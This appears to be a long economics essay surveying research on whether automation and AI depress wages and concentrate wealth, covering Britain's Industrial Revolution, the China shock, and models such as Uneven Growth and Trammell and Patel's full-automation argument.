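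Berg and colleagues also add a sector that robots cannot enter, with work such as home nursing or elementary teaching. In nearly all runs, so many displaced workers move into this sector that its wages fall too. This contradicts a common argument that the sector will support the pay of less skilled workers because people spend more on its services as the economy grows. The exceptions involve small improvements in robots, and wages then rise by only a few percent.

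These losses depend on the assumption that less skilled workers can never become skilled. Berg and colleagues point out that college graduates' share of the hours worked by young American men stayed at 40 percent between 1975 and 2015, even though the extra pay for skill rose by 80 percent. This is good evidence that people respond slowly, but weaker evidence that they would not respond over several generations to a pay gap several times as large.

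The model also leaves out new tasks, which drive the recovery in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, and foreign investment, which could supply the missing warehouses sooner. Both omissions make the transition look longer. The assumption that capitalists do the saving makes it look shorter, because their rising profits pay for the investment that eventually lifts wages. In earlier models by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, young workers do the saving, so a fall in wages reduces investment and each generation can end up poorer than the last.

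Berg and colleagues assume that workers never save, so capitalists own all the capital both before and after the transition. Their results therefore cover wages and shares of income, but do not show whether wealth would spread once wages recovered.

### The Engels' pause

Britain's Industrial Revolution may have followed a similar course. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described an economy in which output soared while workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after him and estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages stagnated most in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

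| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The profit rate doubled, from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, then returned to its old level around 1900.

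Allen explains both the pause and its end by how much property owners saved. Household budgets from the time suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing. New technology made each worker more productive, which, like adding workers, made capital scarce relative to labor, so profits rose and wages stood still. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, and investment grew from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Allen therefore describes the rise in inequality as "self-extinguishing".

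This supports the transition objection, since wages recovered without revolution or confiscation. But the recovery depended on the kind of capital Britain was building. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was only about 0.2 in 1810. Factories, houses and canals were of little use without more workers, so accumulating them made labor more valuable. Robots that do people's work instead reduce labor's share of income, which in Berg and colleagues' model keeps falling as capital accumulates.

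The recovery was also less complete than labor's share suggests. Capital's share of income rose from 20 percent to more than 40 and stayed around that level until the First World War. Labor regained its share mainly from landowners, whose rents shrank relative to the economy. On Allen's figures, the disruption to wages was temporary, but the shift of income toward owners of capital lasted at least until the end of his data.

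### Disputes over the British figures

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this account. He argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's sources, so workers were the main winners. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because real wages depend on what workers' money could buy. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combines the best parts of Clark's price index with those of an older one by Charles Feinstein, and gets a result much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also shows that there is still a pause, though a milder one, when Clark's wage series is used. Feinstein concluded, in an abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

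Most of these series start from daily wages, so historians have to guess how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoid the guess in *Unreal wages?* by using payments to workers hired by the year. They find that the older estimates understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Part of the difference could reflect longer hours rather than higher hourly pay.

A more damaging challenge to Allen is that factory owners may not have gained what workers lost. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labor's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. A cotton worker's pay could keep up with the value of the cloth and still buy less bread. The gap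 between wages and output per worker was also small at first. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, cites Crafts' research as showing that wages grew by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16 percent. If so, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

Rapid population growth may also have held wages down. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills estimate that the English population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year before 1760 without reducing real wages, and by 1.5 percent afterwards. Technology had raised this limit, but the population surged at the same time, and they attribute the slow growth of wages largely to that surge. Allen's own model partly supports them, because the pause in wages disappears when he removes population growth from the simulation. But he argues that population growth alone cannot explain the pause, since the population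 grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

The evidence that wages grew slowly for several decades is strong, but the evidence that machines caused this is much weaker. This limits what we can infer about AI from the episode, particularly in rich countries where the workforce is hardly growing.

### The hand-loom weavers

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces a clearer case, that of the people who wove cotton by hand. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created an enormous demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up the trade. For them, the transition objection was right, and the transition was quick. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day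 week.

Then factories began to mechanize weaving too. Hand-loom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while the pay of factory workers in the cotton industry stayed at about 120 through 1820. Prices changed too little to make up the difference. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

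The power loom probably does not explain the whole fall. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 hand-loom weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a good weaver. The number of hand-loom weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806, because the trade was easy to learn and needed little money to start. The weavers seem to have suffered from crowding in their trade as well as machines, much like the displaced workers in Berg and colleagues' model.

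Few hand-loom weavers left the trade as their pay fell. Britain still had 200,000 to 250,000 of them in the early 1830s, when they earned a fraction of what they once had. Some preferred poverty at home to factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the lack of alternatives mattered more. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and they often replaced skilled men with women and children, whom they could pay less. No other industry was growing fast enough to employ the rest.

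The industry's growing productivity also did little for its factory workers, whose real wages barely rose between about 1820 and 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared gains to the second half of the century, when new tasks spread and workers gained votes and stronger unions. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 64 by 1850, before these gains arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who write that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the new productivity.

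### Places and people after the China shock

British records from this period rarely follow a person from one job to the next, so they cannot show how many displaced weavers eventually found better work. Modern American records make it possible to trace what happened to displaced workers. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have spent more than a decade studying what happened when imports from China began to compete with American factories. Imports differ from automation in many ways, but they too can quickly remove the demand for particular kinds of work.

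In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. The more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labor force. The paper attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the three found that the shock had stopped growing around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in exposed areas were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been.

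*Places versus People*, their latest update, released in 2025 with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, uses records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It finds that the number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the share of residents with a job stayed low. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education, retail and hospitality, and many were poorly paid. Most went to young adults who had been children when the shock began or to immigrants in their first American job, and few went to people who had worked in the factories.

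Most of the former factory workers stayed where they were. The shock reduced moves both into and out of exposed places, although economists often assume that people leave declining areas for growing ones. Most of the workers also stayed in the labor force, but they grew older without fully recovering their lost earnings. Anyone who looked only at the number of jobs in these towns would have concluded by 2019 that the transition was over.

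History therefore supports the transition objection's claim that places and whole economies recover. But recovery took a decade or two in the American towns and perhaps half a century in Britain, and much of the gain went to people who had not suffered the loss. Former spinners did better because their own industry suddenly needed weavers. A displaced worker's best hope may be a similar boom in closely related work, which is not guaranteed.

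The shock also ended in the two bad cases. Machines could replace hand-loom weavers only once, and competition from China leveled off. AI may keep taking over new kinds of work. A displaced worker could then retrain for a job and lose that one too, and a series of temporary transitions could last an entire career.

### Automating the work in which people learn

So far, the economy as a whole has at least ended up richer, but *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes a transition that can leave it permanently poorer. In the paper's model, senior work in a "modern" sector requires experience from junior work there, while a "traditional" sector does not reward experience. If machines take over the junior work, fewer people may gain the experience they need for senior work.

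The mechanism is the timing of pay. Suppose a worker can earn $30,000 a year in the first half of a career and $70,000 in the second, or else take a job that pays $45,000 throughout. The average is $50,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second. But people prefer money sooner, and they pay interest if they borrow against later earnings. If a dollar in the second half of a career is worth 60 cents at its start, the two options are equally attractive:

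30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 and 45 + 0.6 × 45 = 72

Now a machine can do junior work slightly more cheaply than people. Junior pay falls to $28,000. Senior workers become more valuable because the junior work that supports them is cheaper, so their pay rises to $72,000. The career still pays $50,000 on average, but its value at the start is now 28 + 0.6 × 72 = 71.2, so this worker chooses the other job. Pay equals what a worker adds to output in this model, so the economy loses $5,000 a year over the worker's career. Total output falls because the machine saves almost nothing to offset that loss.

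Asriyan and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model if automation affects junior work and its cost savings are small enough. If the savings are large, the direct gain in productivity outweighs the loss of experience. If automation affects senior work instead, junior pay rises relative to senior pay, more people enter the career, and output increases.

The transition is misleading because the gains come first. When firms adopt the machines, the economy still has all its experienced workers, who now have cheaper help, so output rises. Output falls below its original level only as those workers retire and a smaller generation replaces them. Workers who are already senior benefit from the higher senior pay and never had to accept the lower junior pay. Later generations in the same careers are worse off. The transition objection assumes the opposite order, with early pain followed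 by lasting benefits.

In the basic model, output falls even though markets work perfectly and neither firms nor workers make a mistake. No policy can prevent the fall without making somebody worse off. Borrowing constraints can make it larger or smaller. Letting inexperienced people enter senior jobs directly does not remove the problem and can make it worse, because skipping junior work makes them less productive.

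For industrial robots, changes in career choices seem to have reduced the gain in output without turning it into a loss. Asriyan and colleagues classify 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior tasks as open to automation by robots. With cost savings of 30 percent, their model predicts that output, including work at home, rises by 2.6 percent. It would have risen by 3.5 percent if workers had chosen the careers with the highest average pay, so the change in career choices reduces the potential gain by about a quarter. Asriyan and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the model is too simple to support more than a rough estimate.

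Their evidence from American industries is consistent with this. Employment declined more after 1980 in industries where exposure to robots fell more heavily on younger workers, by about 10 percent for a typical difference between industries. In these industries, the remaining workforce also became older, and pay rose more steeply over a career. These are correlations, and industries that relied on young workers may have shrunk for other reasons, but the model predicts all three patterns together.

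Whether AI would have the same effect depends on how much it saves and which work it takes over. An AI system that does a junior programmer's or lawyer's work at slightly lower cost is close to the harmful case, but one that does it almost for free probably is not. If AI learns to do senior work before today's experienced workers retire, the shortage of experience will reduce output much less, though the people who would have filled those senior jobs will have lost them as well as the junior ones.

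## The case that inequality settles at a higher level

Wages can recover without wealth becoming more equal, and the models that predict a wage recovery mostly leave out who owns the capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat all households as a single saver, and Berg and colleagues assume that capitalists own all of it.

Treating all households as one saver also determines what capital can earn. Suppose every family plans for its descendants as it does for itself and has a discount rate of 4 percent, meaning that it values consumption a year from now about 4 percent less than consumption today. If capital earns 5 percent, every family saves more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down to 4 percent. At that point no family wants to become richer or poorer, whether it has $10,000 or $10 million. Capital supply is perfectly elastic, so automation cannot raise the return for long. But any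 distribution of wealth can last forever, so the model does not predict how automation would change the distribution in the long run.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops the assumption that fortunes last. That change alone produces a definite distribution of wealth in the model, and automation makes this distribution permanently more unequal.

### Why the return on wealth stays higher

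Households in the model save, and their wealth grows until a random shock wipes it out and they start again with only their wages. Moll and colleagues call this a dissipation shock. It can represent an heir spending the whole inheritance, a death without a bequest or an investment becoming worthless. In their calibration, 4.5 percent of households suffer one each year, so a fortune lasts 22 years on average. The loss is total only to keep the mathematics simple, and smaller losses would have a similar effect.

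These losses make the capital supply curve slope upward. Because some households are always starting again from nothing, the economy needs a steady flow of new saving to maintain its capital stock. Households will save that much only if the return exceeds their discount rate. Automation increases the amount of capital that firms want relative to labor, so households have to build up wealth faster, which they do only if the return is permanently higher. A household that avoids a loss therefore becomes richer than it would have before automation.

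The size of the effect is

r − ρ = p × σ × net capital share

where r is the return on wealth, ρ (rho) is the discount rate and p is the fraction of households that suffer a shock each year. The symbol σ does not mean the elasticity between capital and labor here. It is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone consumption when the return rises. Moll and colleagues set σ at 2. A return two points above the discount rate then makes a household's wealth grow by 1 percent a year.

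The formula comes from balancing saving against losses. Count the present value of a household's future wages as part of its wealth. This total grows by (r − ρ) ÷ σ a year until a shock arrives. In a steady state, the growth of all households' wealth must replace the capital that shocks destroy:

(r − ρ) ÷ σ × (capital + value of future wages) = p × capital

Capital's fraction of the total in brackets equals the net capital share, so dividing both sides by that total gives the result.

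### How the return affects top inequality

High incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. The Pareto exponent ζ (zeta) determines that factor. When ζ is small, the number falls slowly and very high incomes are more common. Economists therefore use the inverse, 1/ζ, as a measure of inequality at the top. In the basic version of the model,

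1/ζ = net capital share

With a net capital share of 0.2, one household in 32 has a total income of at least twice its wage, and one in 100,000 has at least ten times its wage. With a net capital share of 0.4, these figures become one in 6 and about one in 320.

Inequality, measured by 1/ζ, equals the growth rate of surviving fortunes divided by the rate at which shocks destroy them. More frequent shocks do not reduce inequality if the net capital share stays the same. They end fortunes sooner, but they also make capital scarcer, which raises the return and makes the surviving fortunes grow faster. These effects cancel out, so high wealth turnover is compatible with high inequality, even in the long run.

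This differs from the familiar argument that a higher capital share raises inequality because the rich get more of their income from capital. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980, the top 1 percent of Americans by income received about 15 percent of capital income and 8 percent of labor income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labor to capital would therefore have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their share rose from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012. In *Uneven Growth*, most of the increase in inequality comes from capital ownership becoming more concentrated.

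### What happens to wages

The higher return also takes some of the productivity gain that would otherwise go to workers. For small changes, measured in percent,

productivity gain = labor share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the cost of capital

where the cost of capital is the return plus depreciation. In a single-saver economy, the cost of capital eventually returns to its old level and workers receive the whole gain, as Caselli and Manning found. Moll and colleagues consider automation that raises productivity by 2.5 percent when the capital share is 34.5 percent. If the cost of capital rises by one point from 11.5 percent, capital absorbs about 3 percent, which is more than the entire gain. The average wage falls by roughly 1 percent.

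That fall depends on the productivity gain being small. With a gain of 5 percent, the average wage would have risen by about 3 percent. Inequality at the top would still have increased as much as it did with the smaller gain, because the return in this model depends on the capital share and not on how much automation raises productivity. A very productive form of AI could therefore prove the transition objection right about wages and still leave wealth more concentrated.

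### How large the increase is

The basic model produces too little inequality, with 1/ζ at about 0.2 compared with around 0.7 in recent American data. Moll and colleagues therefore add investment luck. In the extended model, 6.6 percent of households can invest in businesses, which earn a high but uncertain return, and the rest can hold only safe bonds. A few investors do well many years in a row and become extremely rich.

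Moll and colleagues choose their model's settings so that 1/ζ for income is 0.54, the American value in 1980. They then raise the capital share from 34.5 to 42.8 percent, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014, and assume that the automation of routine jobs caused the whole change. 1/ζ rises to 0.65 in the new steady state. They describe this rise as about 75 percent of the estimated American increase in one passage and roughly 70 percent in another. Most of the rise occurs because investors accumulate wealth faster, and a small part because they take more risk.

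The change is easier to picture as a division of income within the top tenth. If the whole top tenth follows a Pareto distribution, the richest 1 percent of the population receive this fraction of its income:

0.1^(1 − 1/ζ)

The top tenth of the group receives 35 percent of the group's income when 1/ζ is 0.54 and 45 percent when it is 0.65. The share going to the other nine tenths falls from 65 percent to 55 percent.

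| Position in the income distribution | Change in income, *Uneven Growth* | Change in income, single-saver model |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | Falls by 5–10% | Rises by 10–18% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | Little change | Rises by 10–18% |
| Top 1% to top 0.5% | Rises by 20% | Rises by 10–18% |
| Top 0.1% | Rises by 55% | Rises by 10–18% |

Both columns start from the same distribution of wages and wealth and use the same improvement in technology. In the single-saver model, the gains are fairly even because wages rise and the temporary increase in returns helps every household in proportion to its wealth. In *Uneven Growth*, wages fall for about 80 percent of workers, by as much as 10 percent near the bottom quarter, and the higher return mainly benefits people with large investments.

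This inequality is persistent, since 1/ζ rises to 0.65 and stays there. Wages let every household that loses its wealth start again, and shocks eventually end almost every fortune. At a rate of 4.5 percent a year, only about one household in 90 avoids a shock for a century, so the people at the top change while the gap between top and bottom stays the same. In the extended version, however, only a fixed group of 6.6 percent of households can invest in businesses and earn the higher return. Investors who lose a fortune can build another, but the other households never gain access to that return. This is closer to a permanent underclass than the basic version, in which everyone earns the same return.

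### Which return matters

The return on safe assets in the United States fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, which seems to conflict with the claim that automation raises the return on wealth. Moll and colleagues attribute most of the fall to an aging population, high saving abroad and slower productivity growth. They also argue that the return on safe assets is the wrong measure, because rich people hold mainly business assets. On three measures, the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020.

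A lower safe rate can even help rich investors, because they and the companies they own borrow. Moll and colleagues estimate that the richest Americans hold about $1.30 of business capital for each dollar of their own wealth. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $30 at 3 percent and invests all $130 at 8 percent. The profit is $9.50, and it rises to $10.10 if the borrowing rate falls to 1 percent.

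Growth matters too, since top fortunes pull away only if they grow faster than the economy. The extended model therefore links inequality to a return gap:

return gap = return on investors' wealth − ρ − σ × growth rate of the economy

Piketty's r − g, the return on capital minus the economic growth rate, is the special case in which σ is 1 and investors reinvest everything. Moll and colleagues estimate that since the 1980s the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Their calibrated model predicts a 1.2-point rise in the gap.

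The estimates answer the objection about safe rates, but they are weaker evidence that automation caused the change. Part of the increase in the gap comes from slower growth. Higher markups and lower taxes on capital would also raise the return, and in the model they affect top inequality exactly as automation does if they raise owners' after-tax share of income by the same amount. Wossnig cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share reflects housing and markups, not productive capital. Housing is a weak objection to *Uneven Growth*, which uses figures for nonfinancial corporations and so leaves out owner-occupied homes. Markups are a more serious objection because they mean automation may be responsible for less of the past increase, though they don't weaken the argument that a higher capital share concentrates wealth.

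### How readily people save

The results also depend on the slope of capital supply, because the mechanism would disappear if supply were perfectly elastic. Moll and colleagues choose p to match saving behavior, not how often people lose real fortunes. With their value, a one-point rise in the return eventually increases the capital stock by roughly 50 percent. They consider this cautious because much of the evidence suggests a weaker response. An upward slope is a reasonable assumption because many other models also have one, including those in which people save for retirement or to protect themselves against losing income, but its steepness is uncertain.

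The economist Ludwig Straub raises a further difficulty. In his model, people with high lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. Automation that shifts income toward these people would increase the supply of capital as well as the demand for it, which would hold down the return. Moll and colleagues leave this effect out, because in their model the distribution of wealth does not affect total saving. They reply that top inequality still increases if rich households end up accumulating wealth faster. Straub's effect could well lead to this, since a rich family can pull ahead by saving more even when the return does not rise.

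### Whether the model fits the American record

A more serious problem with the 75 percent figure is that it compares one steady state with another, while the American increase took only about three decades. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such a fast change, a known weakness of theories in which large fortunes arise from random growth. The change could be faster if some people consistently earned higher returns than others. The calibration is therefore better evidence of the eventual effect of a higher capital share than of what drove inequality between 1980 and 2012.

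The model also understates the role of wages among the very rich. In the new steady state, top earners are increasingly successful investors with modest wages. In American data, capital income accounts for 30 to 70 percent of income growth at the very top, depending on the source and on how researchers classify business owners' profits. Moll and colleagues conclude that technologies other than automation have probably also raised pay at the top.

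### When the return falls

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* reaches a different result for the return on capital. In its model, households move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work and cannot insure against a drop in pay, so they save partly as a precaution. The paper compares steady states with and without automation in two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder to become skilled and quickly makes existing equipment obsolete. In the productivity-led scenario, automation raises productivity more, helps skilled workers more and does much less damage to low-skilled work and old equipment.

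| Compared with no automation | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.80 times | 1.63 times |
| Output | 0.78 times | 1.44 times |
| Consumption | 0.49 times | 1.18 times |

The return on capital falls in both scenarios. Faster obsolescence is an important reason in the adverse scenario, and the larger capital stock lowers the return in the productivity-led one. The comparison shows that automation doesn't always raise the return on capital, but it doesn't refute *Uneven Growth*, because the newer model fixes capital's share of production at 36 percent. The profit from replacing workers goes into a separate stream of income, so automation doesn't raise the demand for capital in the way Moll and colleagues describe.

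Even in the productivity-led scenario, where total consumption rises by 18 percent, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less than similar households would without automation. Their pay falls, and they own too little to benefit much from the growth in capital. Inequality can therefore settle at a higher level even if the return on capital declines.

The result is especially sensitive to whether AI helps people acquire skills. With the adverse technology and the same amount of automation, total consumption is nearly twice as high if AI makes it easier rather than harder to move into skilled work, though still slightly below its level without automation. Domestic ownership of the profits from automation has a much smaller effect on the total. Raising it from zero to 60 percent increases consumption by only 1.5 percent, and households receive these profits in proportion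 to the wealth they already have. The two scenarios are illustrations, but the paper also makes a rough calculation for the current American economy, which puts it near the boundary between them, slightly on the adverse side. This is weak evidence because the figures for AI's effect on pay are assumptions, and modest changes to them reverse the result.

### As the net capital share approaches one

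AI could raise the capital share far above any level recorded in the United States. The table applies the formulas from the basic model in *Uneven Growth* to higher capital shares, with p at 4.5 percent, σ at 2 and the same wage for everyone. Actual inequality is much higher than in the first row because wages and investment luck differ between people, so the direction of the changes matters more than the levels.

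| Net capital share | Return above discount rate | Yearly growth of a surviving fortune | Top 1 percent's share of income | Gini coefficient of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.8 points | 0.9% | 3% | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 3.6 points | 1.8% | 6% | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 5.4 points | 2.7% | 16% | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 7.2 points | 3.6% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 points | 4.3% | 79% | 0.90 |

In each row, inequality is constant once the economy reaches its steady state, even though individual fortunes keep ending. But as the net capital share rises, this turnover disperses wealth more slowly. Shocks destroy 4.5 percent of the wealth of today's rich each year, while the surviving fortunes grow. At a net capital share of 0.20, today's rich lose 3.6 percent of their combined wealth a year, so it halves in about 19 years. At 0.95, they lose only about 0.2 percent a year, so it halves in roughly 300 years.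 Most of them still lose everything, but the few who remain hold almost as much as the whole group did.

As the share approaches one, wages become negligible beside income from capital. A household that starts again has almost nothing compared with the average, and both the top 1 percent's share of income and the Gini coefficient approach their maximum. However, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) prove in the *Supplement to "Uneven Growth"* that the return always stays below ρ + p × σ, which is 9 percentage points above the discount rate in this example. At that ceiling, surviving fortunes would grow by 4.5 percent a year, the same rate at which shocks destroy wealth.

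If capital kept earning more than the ceiling, households would accumulate it without end and the distribution would never settle. This cannot happen in the model because production still needs people, and each additional machine adds less as machines per worker increase. Full automation could remove that limit on accumulation, and the formulas would then no longer apply.

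## The case that concentration grows without limit

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove the limit on accumulation described in *Uneven Growth*, and that inequality would then keep increasing unless governments redistributed capital. They start from Piketty's prediction about capital, which they think was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

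### Piketty's prediction and its critics

Piketty argued that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Piketty thought this was because big funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. He concluded that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation unless governments redistribute heavily or something destroys large fortunes, such as a war or a spendthrift heir.

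Concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only if the assets earn a large part of national income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. For inequality to keep growing, that share would have to rise as owners accumulated more capital, which happens only if capital and labor are gross substitutes.

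If capital and labor are gross complements, accumulating capital can lower its return so much that owners as a group earn less than before. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all do it, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

Most evidence suggests that capital and labor have been gross complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. And the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries. If machines had been good substitutes for people, factories could in effect have reproduced themselves, and each improvement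 in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently.

Critics also objected to how Piketty used published estimates of the elasticity. Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*, a summary of the debate by a Brussels think tank, reports that the economists Lawrence Summers and Matthew Rognlie accused him of confusing gross and net returns. Most estimates ignore depreciation, but owners can accumulate only what remains after they replace worn-out equipment. Rognlie converts one measure into the other as follows:

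net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net return ÷ gross return) × (gross output ÷ net output)

If capital earns 12 percent before depreciation and 6 percent after, and depreciation uses up 18 percent of output, the net elasticity is about 61 percent of the gross one. The gross elasticity would then have to exceed 1.6 for the net capital share to rise, and most estimates are well below that.

Piketty's evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, when both had unusually little capital relative to output. If capital and labor were gross complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie's finding that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions if one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices. In a passage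 quoted by Bruegel, Piketty makes the more limited claim that a larger gap between the return on capital and economic growth lets an economy sustain a higher level of inequality, which would be persistent rather than self-reinforcing.

Piketty's critics have the better case about the past, but that doesn't make his prediction less plausible for an automated economy. The more capital accumulation has depended on a supply of workers, the more will change if that dependence ends.

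### Growth driven by capital alone

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would not depend on their labor.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the simplest case, in which machines and people are interchangeable:

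output = A × capital + B × labor

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and it is also the return on capital before depreciation. B is the output of one worker. Once there is so much capital that the labor term hardly matters, output is roughly A × capital. If savers invest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s × A − d

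Suppose 100 machines produce enough in a year to pay for 25 new ones, and savers invest 40 percent of that output. They build ten machines and five old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 5 percent. The number built rises with the stock, so growth stays at 5 percent a year, and a stock of 400 machines becomes 420, then 441. The return stays at 25 percent before depreciation because the millionth machine, like the first, can work without a person.

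Wages don't change in this simple case, but if labor initially receives 60 percent of income, its share falls to 13 percent when capital has grown tenfold and to 1.5 percent when it has grown a hundredfold.

When capital is a good but imperfect substitute for labor, the return on capital falls at first as owners add more of it, then levels off. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and an initial capital share of 40 percent, the return never falls below 40 percent of its original level. With an elasticity of one or less, it would fall toward zero. An elasticity above one doesn't guarantee endless growth, because the amount owners invest at the lowest return must also exceed depreciation.

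In this imperfect case, a hundredfold increase in capital raises wages to 4.6 times their original level, while labor's share of income falls to 13 percent.

Full automation may also arrive without a sudden leap in AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Suppose a robot that could do any job cost $200,000 a year, while a worker earned $50,000. If wages grew by 2 percent a year, the robot would become cheaper after 70 years. Slow progress in AI would therefore delay full automation but not prevent it, as long as such robots are possible and wages keep growing.

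Full automation is less certain to bring the capital share close to one. People might soon have as many machine-made goods as they want and spend the rest of their money on things they prefer to get from other people, such as live performances. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Trammell told Patel that the effect on the capital share is ambiguous, but he still expects it to rise because machines also create new kinds of goods. A Mongolian of the distant past who thought only of horses, yurts, yogurt and singers might have predicted that rich people would one day spend nearly all their money on singers, because he would not have foreseen the new goods they could buy.

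### How unequal the starting point is

If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would be exactly as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and at 0.75 for wealth. Their essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that is no longer online, but Trammell now suspects that figure was a mistake. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own.

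Income inequality could rise above 0.75 because poorer people own the wrong kinds of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots. The land under it usually isn't worth much either. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Companies are likely to gain more from automation, and their ownership is much more concentrated. The wealthiest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold. The next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Even if ownership were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. The true value is probably well above that because ownership within the top 1 percent is very unequal. Ownership of private AI startups is even more concentrated.

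Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might reach a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 is only an illustration, since the actual figure depends on which assets automation makes more valuable, but it is reasonable to expect a figure above 0.75 if company shares gain more value than houses.

### From a high level to a spiral

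Inequality would stay at this high level if, after the transition, everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and nobody suffered a shock to their wealth. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so each would keep its share of the total. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ between people, which would make inequality grow from there.

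Suppose an economy has 100 people, and ten of them own 75 percent of the capital. Wages are negligible. The ten large owners save 80 percent of their income and the other ninety save 60 percent. If capital earns 10 percent, the large fortunes grow by 8 percent a year and the small ones by 6 percent.

| Return on capital | Large owners' share at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
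| 10% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% | 97% | 99.8% |

The same difference in saving has a larger effect when the return is higher, because the gap between the two growth rates widens from 2 percentage points to 6. More productive machines would therefore make everyone richer and concentrate wealth faster.

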